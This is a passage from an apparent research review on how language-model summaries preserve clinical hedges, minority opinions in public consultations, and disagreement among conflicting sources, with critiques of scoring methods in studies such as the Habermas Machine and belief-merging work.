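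But the direct test was much easier than the summary task, because Gemini only had to judge the certainty of one identified diagnosis in a short snippet. The full documents average 572 words and nearly eight pairs, and the summary task doesn't point out the hedges. Model judges show a similar gap, since they are better at checking for a named item than at detecting an omission. The direct test makes it unlikely that Gemini can't interpret "possible", but it can't show whether the model detects a hedge and drops it for brevity or never takes account of it.

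The 78.4% and the 45.6% are also hard to compare. Negations, which are easy, make up a fifth of the direct test but over a third of the benchmark. The "correct" answers in the direct test came from the rule-based program, so Gemini may have been right in some cases where the two disagreed.

### Problems with the scoring

Two authors with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the source pairs and found 82% correct. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.61. Du and colleagues report no such check on the outputs and don't explain how, after finding a diagnosis, they assigned a level to the wording around it.

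If they used the same list of cues, they would have missed many ordinary hedges. The full list contains "might be", "might represent" and "might reflect", but not "might have", so "You might have pneumonia" would count as a definite diagnosis. The search for the diagnosis could also fail if the vocabulary doesn't link "a blood clot in the lung" to "pulmonary embolism". Both problems would affect the patient rewrites most, so some of the gap between the two tasks may come from the scoring.

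The list is also inconsistent. "Possible" and "could be" appear under two levels, and "concern for" has one level in the main text and another in the appendix. Even a consistent list would have limits. According to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), earlier systems using fixed lists of hedging phrases were unreliable because radiologists differ widely in how they interpret the phrases.

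A bigger problem is that 35% of the benchmark's pairs describe absent conditions, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which aren't hedged. Du and colleagues don't break down the results of the two writing tasks by level, so these pairs could have raised or lowered the published rates. Suppose that absent conditions still appeared in Gemini's basic summaries as often as everything else. If all of them kept their level, only 16% of the hedged diagnoses did. If the scoring recognised none of them, the figure for hedged diagnoses would be 70%. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 46% could be far from the rate for hedged diagnoses alone.

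The four published outcomes also don't add up to 100%. No outcome is reported for 7 to 10% of the surviving pairs in the summaries and 12 to 16% of those in the patient rewrites. This is a guess, but they may be negations that the scoring missed, since "you do not have" isn't on the list either.

The benchmark has no level for diagnoses stated outright, so it can't detect when a model turns "pneumonia" into "possible pneumonia". The 1 to 2% rate of added hedging covers only cues that became weaker, so it isn't evidence that models rarely add doubt to a firm statement.

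All three models date from 2025, and Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are the small, cheap versions in their families. Larger or newer models may keep more hedges.

### Tests that don't rely on a list of cues

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a model judge which of two texts sounded more certain, instead of using the list. People disagreed a good deal about this, but the judge matched their consensus better than the average person did. Five models rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports. Belem and colleagues had chosen half of these sentences because they contained a marker such as "suggests".

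Ordinary paraphrasing changed the certainty of 24 to 38% of the sentences, and simplifying them for patients changed 12.5 to 27%. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when they simplified. This suggests that models can use plain language without dropping hedges, at least when they rewrite one sentence at a time. It doesn't directly contradict Du and colleagues, who compared patient rewrites with summaries of whole documents.

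The changes were also less one-sided across the medical and scientific texts, where most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the clinical benchmark, diagnoses became definite at least 12 times as often as they became more hedged. A list that counts unfamiliar hedges as certainty and can't detect doubt added to a firm diagnosis would produce this kind of imbalance.

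Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, in effect a temperature of 0, increased the changes in certainty, so the setting Du and colleagues used may have made their models look worse. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite effect for generalised conclusions. Repeated paraphrasing also increased the changes in certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

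Repeated rewriting is a realistic concern, because models now both read and write medical records. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had a model rewrite a passage from the record of each of 300 hospital stays, adding a condition that the record didn't otherwise mention and wording it as an unresolved possibility. Other models then wrote the discharge summary's account of each stay.

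The summaries left out most of the planted diagnoses. The main model passed on 25% of those that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16% of those that rarely do, a difference that was not statistically significant. The diagnoses that were passed on almost always kept their hedge, and the condition was stated as confirmed in at most 0.6% of all cases. For the main model, that is no more than about 4% of the diagnoses it passed on, compared with the 38 to 45% that became definite in the clinical benchmark.

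Several differences could explain the contrast. A model judge scored the summaries and could accept any wording that meant "possible". The planted hedges were explicit, whereas real notes often hedge with a bare question mark or an aside. Most of the models tested were also newer, though all were open-weight models run locally, not the strongest available. A clinician checked 24 cases and agreed with the judge in 22 of them about whether the diagnosis appeared in the summary. The clinician found the diagnosis in ten summaries, and it was still described as only possible in all ten.

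Summaries that kept the hedge could still cause harm. The clinician judged that 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were possibilities the record did not support. Seven of those appeared in the summaries, and five of the seven seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. Scores for the whole document did not reveal the problem, as with BERTScore in the clinical benchmark.

### Hedges in summaries of spoken Japanese

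All of these texts came from clinicians, who hedge in a formal written style. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied speech instead. They had a small model, Qwen2-7B, summarise transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about medical topics. They counted formal hedges such as "it is considered that" separately from conversational ones such as "I feel that" or "kind of".

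Hedges fell from roughly 50 per 1,000 words in the transcripts to 14 in the summaries. Conversational hedges fell by about four fifths, to 9 per 1,000 words, while formal ones rose to about 5. Words that express certainty and words that express tentativeness both became less frequent. The summaries had shifted from the style of speech to that of an explanatory article, rather than simply becoming more assertive than the videos.

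This is compatible with the clinical results, because the two studies measured different things. Wake and colleagues counted hedges across a whole text and did not check whether each claim kept its hedge. A summary can drop "might" from a claim about a cancer treatment, add "in some cases" to other sentences, and end up with more formal hedges than the original. The source material also matters. Many hedges in conversation are close to filler, and losing "kind of" often changes nothing, whereas "cannot exclude" in a radiology report is attached to a specific diagnosis. The studies also used different languages and models.

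The change of style may still have consequences. Wake and colleagues had a different model classify each video as medically sound or misleading. It labeled only 1 of the 64 misleading videos sound when given the full transcripts, but 32 when given the summaries. It more often labeled sound videos misleading when it had the full transcripts, getting 6 of the 10 wrong, compared with 2 when it had the summaries. But its overall accuracy was 90.5% with the transcripts and 54.1% with the summaries.

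Lost hedges cannot fully explain this. The summaries also contained less emotional language and proportionally more technical and institutional terms, which may have made poor advice look respectable. In another condition, a model selected the medical sentences without changing their wording. The use of hedges did not change significantly, but the number of misleading videos that passed as sound still rose from 1 to 9. In a sample of eight videos, the model had missed 77% of the relevant sentences.

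## Minority opinions in summaries of public consultations

A public consultation can have thousands of contributors who want different things, and the officials running it may read only a summary. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language-model summaries represent these contributors. They found that the summaries represented people with uncommon opinions slightly but consistently less well than others. It is harder to tell whether the summaries left those opinions out.

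### Collecting opinions and ratings

Zhu and colleagues collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States by asking ten questions, each to a separate group of 300. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI has changed the respondent's life. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions.

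Six new participants then rated each summary. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (which Zhu and colleagues call *representativeness*), how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

These 4,500 raters had not written any of the opinions being summarized, so a rater with an unusual view could give an accurate summary a low score because nobody in that batch had expressed that view. The score measures how closely a summary matches the rater's own opinion, which is slightly different from whether it kept the opinions it was supposed to report.

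### A judge trained on the ratings

To score many more summaries than people could read, Zhu and colleagues trained a judge from DeBERTa, a small language model that processes text but doesn't write it. They trained it on 80% of the ratings to predict the four scores from the question, one person's opinion and the summary. On the remaining ratings, its predictions of representativeness had a correlation of 0.50 with the real scores, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-5, given five examples, reached 0.42. The trained judge had a much bigger lead on informativeness and balance.

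With a correlation of 0.50, the judge accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the scores, which is too little to trust its score for any one person. Errors partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of opinions, but not if the judge errs in the same direction for everyone with an unusual view. On two new topics, the rank correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20, so anyone using the judge for a different consultation would probably have to collect new ratings first.

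The main comparison covered 18 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen families, none newer than 2025. Zhu and colleagues prompted them for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages instead of absolute numbers, and did not mention minority views. The judge scored each summary against every opinion in its batch. Averaged over the four scores, the models ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini, or from 3.4 to 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale. A score of 0 corresponds to −1 on the raters' scale and a score of 1 to 7, because Zhu and colleagues extended it to accommodate comparisons between summaries.

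According to the paper's introduction, the summaries were also sensitive to the order of the opinions, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study for this claim. But Zhu and colleagues found no consistent effect of order when they tested two models with up to 1,000 opinions.

### Two definitions of a minority

For the minority test, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would have a positive or negative impact, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed respondents' lives. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question at once.

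The researchers identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and those who answered "no" or "not sure" as the rest. Second, they used a program that converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then looked for outliers, which are opinions in sparser regions than their nearest neighbours. On tariffs, the program searched the positive, negative and neutral replies separately and selected the most unusual tenth of each, 108 in all. On AI, it searched within eight clusters of similar replies.

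The table shows how much lower the minority's representativeness score was, with the difference in points on the five-point scale in brackets.

| Minority identified by | Tariff policy | AI's effect on life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | up to 0.08 (0.64 points) | about 0.02 (0.16 points) |
| Outlier detection | 0.03 on average (0.24 points) | 0.04 on average (0.32 points) |

Every model had a gap in the same direction with self-report, and most did with outlier detection. Zhu and colleagues also ran the outlier test on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions per question. The average gap was 0.036. Each model's average was between 0.031 and 0.040, so switching models would have made little difference to the gap.

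As a control, they split the opinions at random into groups of the same relative sizes, and the gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002. This rules out group size as the explanation. The paper also reports that the minority gap on the ten questions is 34.4 times the random one, but this ratio is a poor measure of how serious the gap is. Random groups should differ by almost nothing, so even a tiny real difference would produce a large ratio.

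### What the gap measures

The outlier search ran within each side of the tariff question, so it selected supporters and opponents with unusual reasons. Neither definition identifies the people on the less popular side. A summary could therefore describe that side fully and still have a large gap, or ignore it and show no gap if it treated usual and unusual reasons alike.

The two groups hardly overlap either. The published figures seem to imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people in the tariff group belonged to both minorities, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues' examples help explain this. One self-described minority member wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, which many others also thought. One outlier used AI for help with brewing kombucha.

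A summary of 1,000 replies can leave out a comment about kombucha without misleading anyone. Outliers are by definition unlike the other opinions, so almost any summary that concentrates on common themes will resemble them less. Some of this difference therefore results from how the program selected the outliers.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that models overlook the self-described minority because its members write with less confidence or clarity. That is plausible, but the judge may also give vague opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. Scoring the same opinions against careful human-written summaries would help separate these explanations, but the study had none. The judge rated summaries as less representative of unusual opinions, but these ratings don't measure how many of those opinions the summaries omitted.

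### Proportional room and bare mention

A representativeness score also combines the questions of how much room a summary should give a minority position and whether it should mention that position at all. Suppose a council asks residents whether to close a street to cars and receives 1,000 replies. Of these, 950 support the plan and 50 (5%) oppose it because disabled residents rely on being driven to their doors.

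If space is proportional, an objection raised by 5% of respondents gets 20 words in a 400-word summary. That is enough for the 14-word sentence "About 5% object because cars could no longer bring disabled residents to their doors". In a 100-word summary, the objection gets five words, enough for "A few residents are opposed" but not for their reason. Including the reason would take nearly three times the minority's proportional share. Without it, the council would know that some residents object but not that an exemption for some vehicles might address their objection.

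Mentioning every view wouldn't work either. In proportion to its support, a view held by five people out of 1,000 would get two words in the longer summary. Forty such views with a 14-word sentence each would take 560 words, more than the whole summary. Someone has to decide which views matter, and the number of supporters is only one consideration. The kombucha comment can probably be left out, but the objection about access deserves a sentence even if only five people raise it, since it could change the council's decision.

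A summary can mention a minority opinion and still misrepresent it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes between including a speaker in a summary of a debate and representing the speaker's position faithfully. If 50 people objected to a proposal, a summary that said "A few residents complained about parking" would include them without representing their objections faithfully.

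It would therefore make sense to check separately whether a consultation summary includes each important position, gives the reason for it, and accurately represents its support. Telling the model to look for minority positions may help with the first of these. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), which proposes a formal way to merge contradictory claims, notes that an earlier prompting method helped larger models cover minority opinions better but was less reliable with small ones.

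### How an average hides the loss

Suppose all 1,000 residents rate the council's summary from 1 to 5. The first version includes the objection about access, and everyone gives it a 4. A second version drops the objection and uses the space for more of the supporters' reasons. The 950 supporters give it 4.2 on average, while the 50 objectors give it a 1.

| | Summary with the objection | Summary without it |
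|---|---|---|
| Average among 950 supporters | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Average among 50 objectors | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of all ratings | 4.00 | 4.04 |

The overall average rises even though the objectors' position has disappeared from the summary. A council that chose the summary with the highest average would choose the wrong one, and a developer who trained a model to raise that average would make the same mistake. Reporting a separate average for each group reveals the problem, but this requires knowing who belongs to which group.

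The ranking of the 18 models has the same weakness. If a tenth of the opinions score 0.036 lower on representativeness, closing the gap would raise the average for that score by 0.0036 and the average of all four scores, which determines the ranking, by only 0.0009. The published margins of error are between 0.003 and 0.006, so a model could solve the problem that Zhu and colleagues found without visibly moving up their table. This supports the call in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* for tests of deliberative quality instead of user satisfaction.

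### The Habermas Machine

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable picture of how AI treats dissent. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for small groups to endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

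In a typical session, about five people privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 16 candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues had trained it on well-rated statements from earlier groups. A smaller model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person had written. The system used these predicted rankings as equally weighted votes in a simulated election and returned the winning statement.

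The participants themselves ranked several statements produced in this way. They then wrote criticisms of the top-ranked statement, and the system repeated the process with the criticisms added. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68% of cases. To check that people didn't simply favour whatever came later, Tessler and colleagues also compared statements written with and without the criticisms. Groups preferred those written with the criticisms.

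For the comparison with people, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the 56% as the share of participants who preferred the AI, which is a different quantity. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

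This comparison covered only first drafts, because the human mediators had no round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority view or summarised the opinions fairly. The preference for the machine's statements is therefore not evidence that it treated minorities better than the human mediators.

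### How it treated dissent

The main evidence on minorities comes from a different analysis, in which Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then calculated how far the statement leaned towards each side. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because people in the minority objected to the first version and the system took their objections into account.

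If the majority's opinions were at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, a minority weight of 0.36 would put the statement at 0.64. The weight describes only the statement's overall position, so a bland compromise could score 0.36 without giving any of the minority's reasons. The placement is also approximate, since an opinion's position on the line correlated at 0.64 with the writer's own rating of the issue.

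Participants' views also changed. After the discussions, the majority had grown in 29 to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority had grown in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because more of the statements leaned that way. They repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population and found a similar increase in agreement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but most came from an online recruitment platform.

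### Later replies

No independent replication of these experiments is known, but several papers have questioned how to interpret them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority's influence is an average across groups, so no particular minority is guaranteed any influence. The paper proposes a voting rule that would guarantee it and let minority groups avoid the statements they dislike most.

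If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, the Habermas Machine's election method always picks it. In the street example, a statement without the objection about access would win if all 950 supporters preferred it, however strongly the other 50 disliked it. People may be happy to acknowledge their opponents' concerns, and the weight of 0.36 suggests that many were. But this protection comes from the participants' goodwill and the way the candidate statements are written, not from the vote. Tessler and colleagues expect that the method could extend to hundreds of people, but they tested only groups of up to five, where a single dissenter is at least 20% of the group.

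*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the result "underdetermined", because high ratings could mean that participants had worked through their differences or that the system had found wording everyone could tolerate. Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. Agreement on the issues themselves rose by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups who only read each other's opinions. Wording alone is unlikely to explain that difference, though it doesn't show that people changed their minds because of better reasons.

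According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe raised a more basic objection in 2025, arguing that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may work against the theory it is named after. Tessler and colleagues respond to a similar worry in their paper, saying that a group statement can report a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement.

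### Describing opinions and finding agreement

The two studies don't contradict each other, because their tasks differ. A consultation summary should tell an outsider what people think, including where they disagree, while a group statement should be something its members will accept. For example, the librarian's colleagues might all endorse "Late opening should continue, provided that nobody has to close the building alone." This is an excellent group statement because it meets Dana's objection and lets the others keep what they want. But it is an inaccurate summary of the notes, since Dana opposed late opening and nobody had proposed that condition.

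People in the minority could see the Habermas Machine's draft and object to it, and the revised statement then moved towards them, but the 1,000 people in the tariff study had no chance to respond to a draft. The Habermas Machine had also been trained on thousands of participants' ratings, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose models a short prompt. Letting some respondents correct a draft might therefore help consultation summaries as well, though neither study tested this.

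Other systems avoid putting everything into one statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis, which groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and so shows where they disagree. The paper also describes a method for choosing several statements that together represent opinions in proportion to their support.

The Habermas Machine could do something similar. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that its prompt could ask for areas of disagreement instead of consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". These statements would be much closer to summaries. But if the system still chose among them by predicted endorsement, it would favour the account that most participants liked, and a majority might well like one that understated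 the size of the minority.

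## Summaries of sources that contradict each other

When sources contradict each other, whoever combines them has to decide which positions to include and how much weight to give each one. A language model that writes directly from the sources makes these decisions as it writes, and readers see only the result. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues tried separating these decisions from the writing, by having a program combine the sources' claims by a fixed rule before a model puts the result into words.

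They tested it on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, a website whose staff condense critics' verdicts on each film into a short consensus. The test set covers 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film and 21 words per review.

### Merging claims before writing

First, a model (Qwen2.5-72B) reads each review and scores the critic's verdict on seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. Scores range from 0 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable), and aspects the critic doesn't mention stay blank. These scores form the critic's belief set.

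A program then combines the belief sets by *distance-based belief merging*, a method from logic for beliefs that may be inconsistent. It goes through all 128 possible combinations of good and bad verdicts on the seven aspects and calculates each combination's distance to every critic. With plain good-or-bad scores, this is the number of aspects on which the combination and the critic differ. The program keeps the combination with the lowest total distance. If several tie, it averages them.

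Finally, a writing model without access to the reviews turns each merged verdict into a sentence, such as "The script lacks depth and coherence", and then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The rule Aghaebe and colleagues use amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, although they contrast their method with majority voting. Suppose 60 critics praise a script and 34 criticise it. Calling the script good adds 34 to the total distance, which the rule minimises, and calling it bad adds 60. The other aspects don't affect this choice, so the merged verdict is "good", just as it would be if all 94 critics had praised the script. The merged score shows disagreement only when there is an exact tie, which gives a score of one half, and the writing prompt explains only the scores 1 and 0.

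Taking the majority view on each aspect separately can also produce an overall opinion that nobody holds. Suppose one critic dislikes only the plot, another only the script and a third only the pacing. Each aspect is favoured two to one, so the merged summary lists no faults, even though every critic found one.

Merging does differ from voting when claims depend on each other. Suppose a project should go ahead only if it is both affordable and useful. One adviser thinks it is both, another thinks it is affordable but useless, and a third thinks it is useful but too expensive. Majority votes on each question would judge the project affordable and useful but reject it, which is inconsistent. A merging rule allows only consistent positions, and here the advisers' own three positions tie for the lowest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*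 connects such rules to the wider study of how groups combine judgements. The film study set no conditions linking its seven aspects, so it did not use this advantage of merging.

### Results on film reviews

Aghaebe and colleagues compared merging with two methods in which the model that writes the summary also decides how to weigh the reviews. In Fusion-of-N, the model gets all the reviews and is told to write one summary that reflects the full range of opinions. In question-answering prompting, it answers questions about the reviews and then writes the summary from its answers.

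GPT-4.1 listed 8 to 20 opinions from the reviews, checked each against the summary, and then gave the summary scores from 0 to 10. The table shows the scores for coverage (whether the summary includes the important opinions) and contrast (whether it expresses the disagreements between reviewers).

| Model | Fusion-of-N: coverage, contrast | Question answering: coverage, contrast | Merging: coverage, contrast |
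|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03, 6.66 | not reported | 6.88, 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17, 6.36 | 5.04, 2.66 | 7.13, 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09, 6.68 | 5.30, 2.78 | 7.03, 6.63 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.84, 3.25 | 4.99, 2.13 | 7.21, 6.79 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.45, 1.18 | 4.30, 1.95 | 6.89, 6.42 |

With Fusion-of-N, GPT-5 and the two Qwen models covered the critics' opinions about as well as the pipeline did, but the LLaMA models did far worse. So a capable model can match explicit merging, but a developer can't assume that another model will. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as LLaMA-8B but scored about twice as high. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in summaries of multiple news articles, also found that mid-sized models treated the material more fairly than larger ones. In that study, the effect of corrective prompts depended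 heavily on the model.

Some of the LLaMA failures had little to do with disagreement. For the film *The Words*, both LLaMA models responded to the Fusion-of-N prompt with programming material instead of a summary. The average scores combine failures like this with real difficulty in weighing opinions. BERTScore, which did not detect lost hedges in the clinical benchmark, barely reflected the problem, with scores of 0.83 for LLaMA-3B and 0.84 for GPT-5.

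The contrast scores for merging are harder to interpret. Apart from ties, the writing models had no information about how the critics were split, so they couldn't accurately report that some liked the script and others didn't. Yet four of the five scored between 6.4 and 6.8 for expressing disagreement. The judge may have counted contrasts between parts of a film as contrasts between critics. In one published example, LLaMA-3B's merged summary of *The Words* contrasts strong performances and visuals with a shallow plot.

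None of the five merged summaries of *The Words* mentions that any critics disagreed. With Fusion-of-N, GPT-5 wrote that the performances "receive some praise" and Qwen3-14B wrote that "some appreciate its ambition", although the paper labels the Qwen summary "disagreement compressed". GPT-5's average contrast score also fell from 6.66 to 5.13 when the model worked from merged verdicts, which would be expected if merging had removed the disagreement.

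The scores also cover all the films, although another model found openly opposed verdicts for only about 40% of them. Aghaebe and colleagues inspected the summaries of 50 films and saw the same pattern as the judge, but they had picked films on which the scores diverged and used no independent raters. The results are fairly good evidence that merging makes weaker models more consistent, but much less convincing evidence that it preserves disagreement.

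### The invented middle

Adding up distances is one way to merge beliefs. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) lists two other widely used options, taking the largest distance and using a refinement called GMax. The film study used only the total, and a different rule can completely change the result.

Suppose three consultants conclude that a new bus lane has shortened journeys, reduced accidents and raised shop takings. A fourth denies all three. A synthesis can accept any combination of these claims, and its distance from a consultant's view is the number of claims on which the two differ.

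| Synthesis | Distance from each of the three | Distance from the fourth | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all three claims | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accepts two | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Accepts one | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Accepts none | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The lowest total is 3, for accepting all three claims. That is the majority's view, and the fourth consultant disappears from the synthesis.

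Minimising the largest distance protects whoever would be furthest from the result. Choosing either real view leaves someone at a distance of 3, whereas any mixture leaves nobody further away than 2. The six possible mixtures tie. One is that the bus lane has shortened journeys and reduced accidents but has not raised takings. All four consultants would reject every mixture, because each implies that some of the effects occurred and others did not.

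GMax breaks some of these ties. *Distributing Knowledge into Simple Bases* (2016) defines it as a rule that sorts the distances from largest to smallest and compares the sorted lists in order. Accepting two claims gives 2, 1, 1, 1, and accepting one gives 2, 2, 2, 1. The first list is lower at the second number, so GMax keeps the three mixtures that accept two claims, which are closer to the majority but still match no source.

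The largest-distance rule would return the same six mixtures even if 300 consultants affirmed the claims and only one denied them. *A Forgetting-based Approach to Merging Knowledge Bases* (2013) calls this property majority independence. Averaging the six mixtures, as the film study does with ties, would give each claim a score of one half, as if the consultants were evenly divided.

When sources disagree about whether takings rose, a position halfway between them isn't more likely to be true just because it is halfway. A middle position can be a good outcome when people are choosing what to do, such as the compromise the librarian's colleagues might reach on late opening.

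### Naming who holds what

A synthesis can avoid both problems by attributing the positions: "Three consultants conclude that the bus lane has shortened journeys, reduced accidents and raised shop takings, but a fourth disputes all three." That takes 22 words without giving the fourth consultant's reasons, while stating the majority's view as fact takes 12. Attribution needs more words as the number of different positions grows. Seven good-or-bad verdicts on a film can combine in 128 ways, so 94 critics could each hold a different view of it.

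Counts for each claim take less space but don't show which consultants accepted which claims. "Three of the four consultants accept each claim" is true here, but it would also be true if one consultant accepted everything and the other three each rejected a different claim. Readers couldn't tell one thorough sceptic from three people with minor reservations, though they would still learn much more from counts than from a merged verdict. The film pipeline has these numbers before it merges the belief sets and could pass them to the writing model, but Aghaebe and colleagues did not test this.

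Asking a model to acknowledge disagreement may not be enough. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models sets of web pages that took opposite sides on 100 contested questions, and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject of each question. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, another asked for caution and all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules about hedging, attributing information and noting conflicts.

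Liu and colleagues split each report into single claims and checked each one against every page. They counted a claim as contested if at least one page supported it and another contradicted it, so a lower share is better. For GPT-5.4-Mini, 51% of claims were contested without instructions and about 50% with either set. GPT-5.4-Nano's share fell from 53% to 51%. For Qwen3-32B, the brief request lowered the share from 54% to 52%, but the detailed rules raised it to 56%.

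The measure may explain part of this. If the sentence about the four consultants stays whole, each consultant's report supports part of it and the sentence counts as uncontested. Splitting it into "the bus lane raised takings" and "the bus lane did not raise takings" produces two contested claims, even though the original sentence described the disagreement accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest that their detailed rules led the models to write more statements of this kind. The results therefore show only that this score can't detect much benefit from the instructions, not that the instructions failed.

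### Conflicts to resolve and conflicts to report

Attributing conflicting claims to their sources isn't always the right response. If one web page gives this year's figure and another gives an old one, presenting them as two schools of thought would mislead the reader. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted the ways sources can differ and specified a suitable response to each.

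- **No conflict:** The sources agree, apart from wording or detail. The model should answer directly.
- **Complementary information:** Different answers can all be correct. Whether public transport is faster than driving, for example, depends on the city. The model should combine the answers without presenting them as a debate.
- **Conflicting opinions or research:** The answers can't all be correct and the question is open, such as whether people are fundamentally good. The model should describe the different views neutrally.
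- **Outdated information:** The answer has changed, as with the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage. The model should use the latest figure and may mention the older ones.
- **Misinformation:** A source is wrong. The model should ignore it.

A model should resolve the last two kinds of conflict but report conflicting opinions or research. Researchers don't fully agree about how openly it should resolve a conflict. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses the same five types but requires the answer to identify outdated sources. This makes the answer longer, but lets a reader who remembers the old figure know that it has been replaced rather than disputed.

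Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, each with about nine Google search results, and had experts label the type of conflict. They then had models answer the questions using the results. A plain prompt gave only the question and the results. A two-step method had the model predict the type of conflict before answering, and a third condition supplied the experts' label. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning, responded in the expected way, according to a model judge.

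| Relation between the sources | Plain prompt | Type predicted first | True type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the plain prompt, the model did worst on live disputes, often giving only one view or strongly favouring one. Its score more than doubled when it had to identify the type of conflict first, so it could describe a dispute but often didn't without that instruction.

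The size of this failure is uncertain. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the experiment on 406 of the questions with the same model, without extended reasoning, and with their own instructions for the judge. The plain prompt handled 82.4% of the live disputes as expected, compared with 36.2% in the original experiment. Supplying the true type raised this to 97.1%. Across all questions, the true type helped according to both of their judges, but a predicted type helped according to only one. Neither study gave its judges the search results, so they couldn't check whether an answer had left out one of the views.

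Identifying the type is also difficult. The best model in the original study was right 65.3% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.0% in the later one. In the later study, Khatri and colleagues also tested models that choose between fixed options instead of writing text. One of them, Jev 1.13, estimated the probability that all the answers to a question could be correct. Its estimates averaged 0.81 for complementary information and 0.69 for live disputes. When a program used such estimates to choose the type, it classified 89 of 102 disputes as complementary. An answer based on that label would combine opposing views into a single account.

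### False balance

The opposite mistake is *false balance*, which means presenting a settled question as open or giving a weak position about the same standing as a strong one. Cattan and colleagues examined 40 of Gemini's poor answers and found that the model frequently hedged or listed several possible answers when the sources agreed or when some were merely out of date. The same model also resolved disputes it should have reported.

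In one example, a model was asked how many people had visited the International Space Station. It gave a figure of 258 from May 2022 and added that other sources put it at over 260. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified the lower numbers as older. The figures differ because the total rises whenever someone visits for the first time, not because anyone disputes it.

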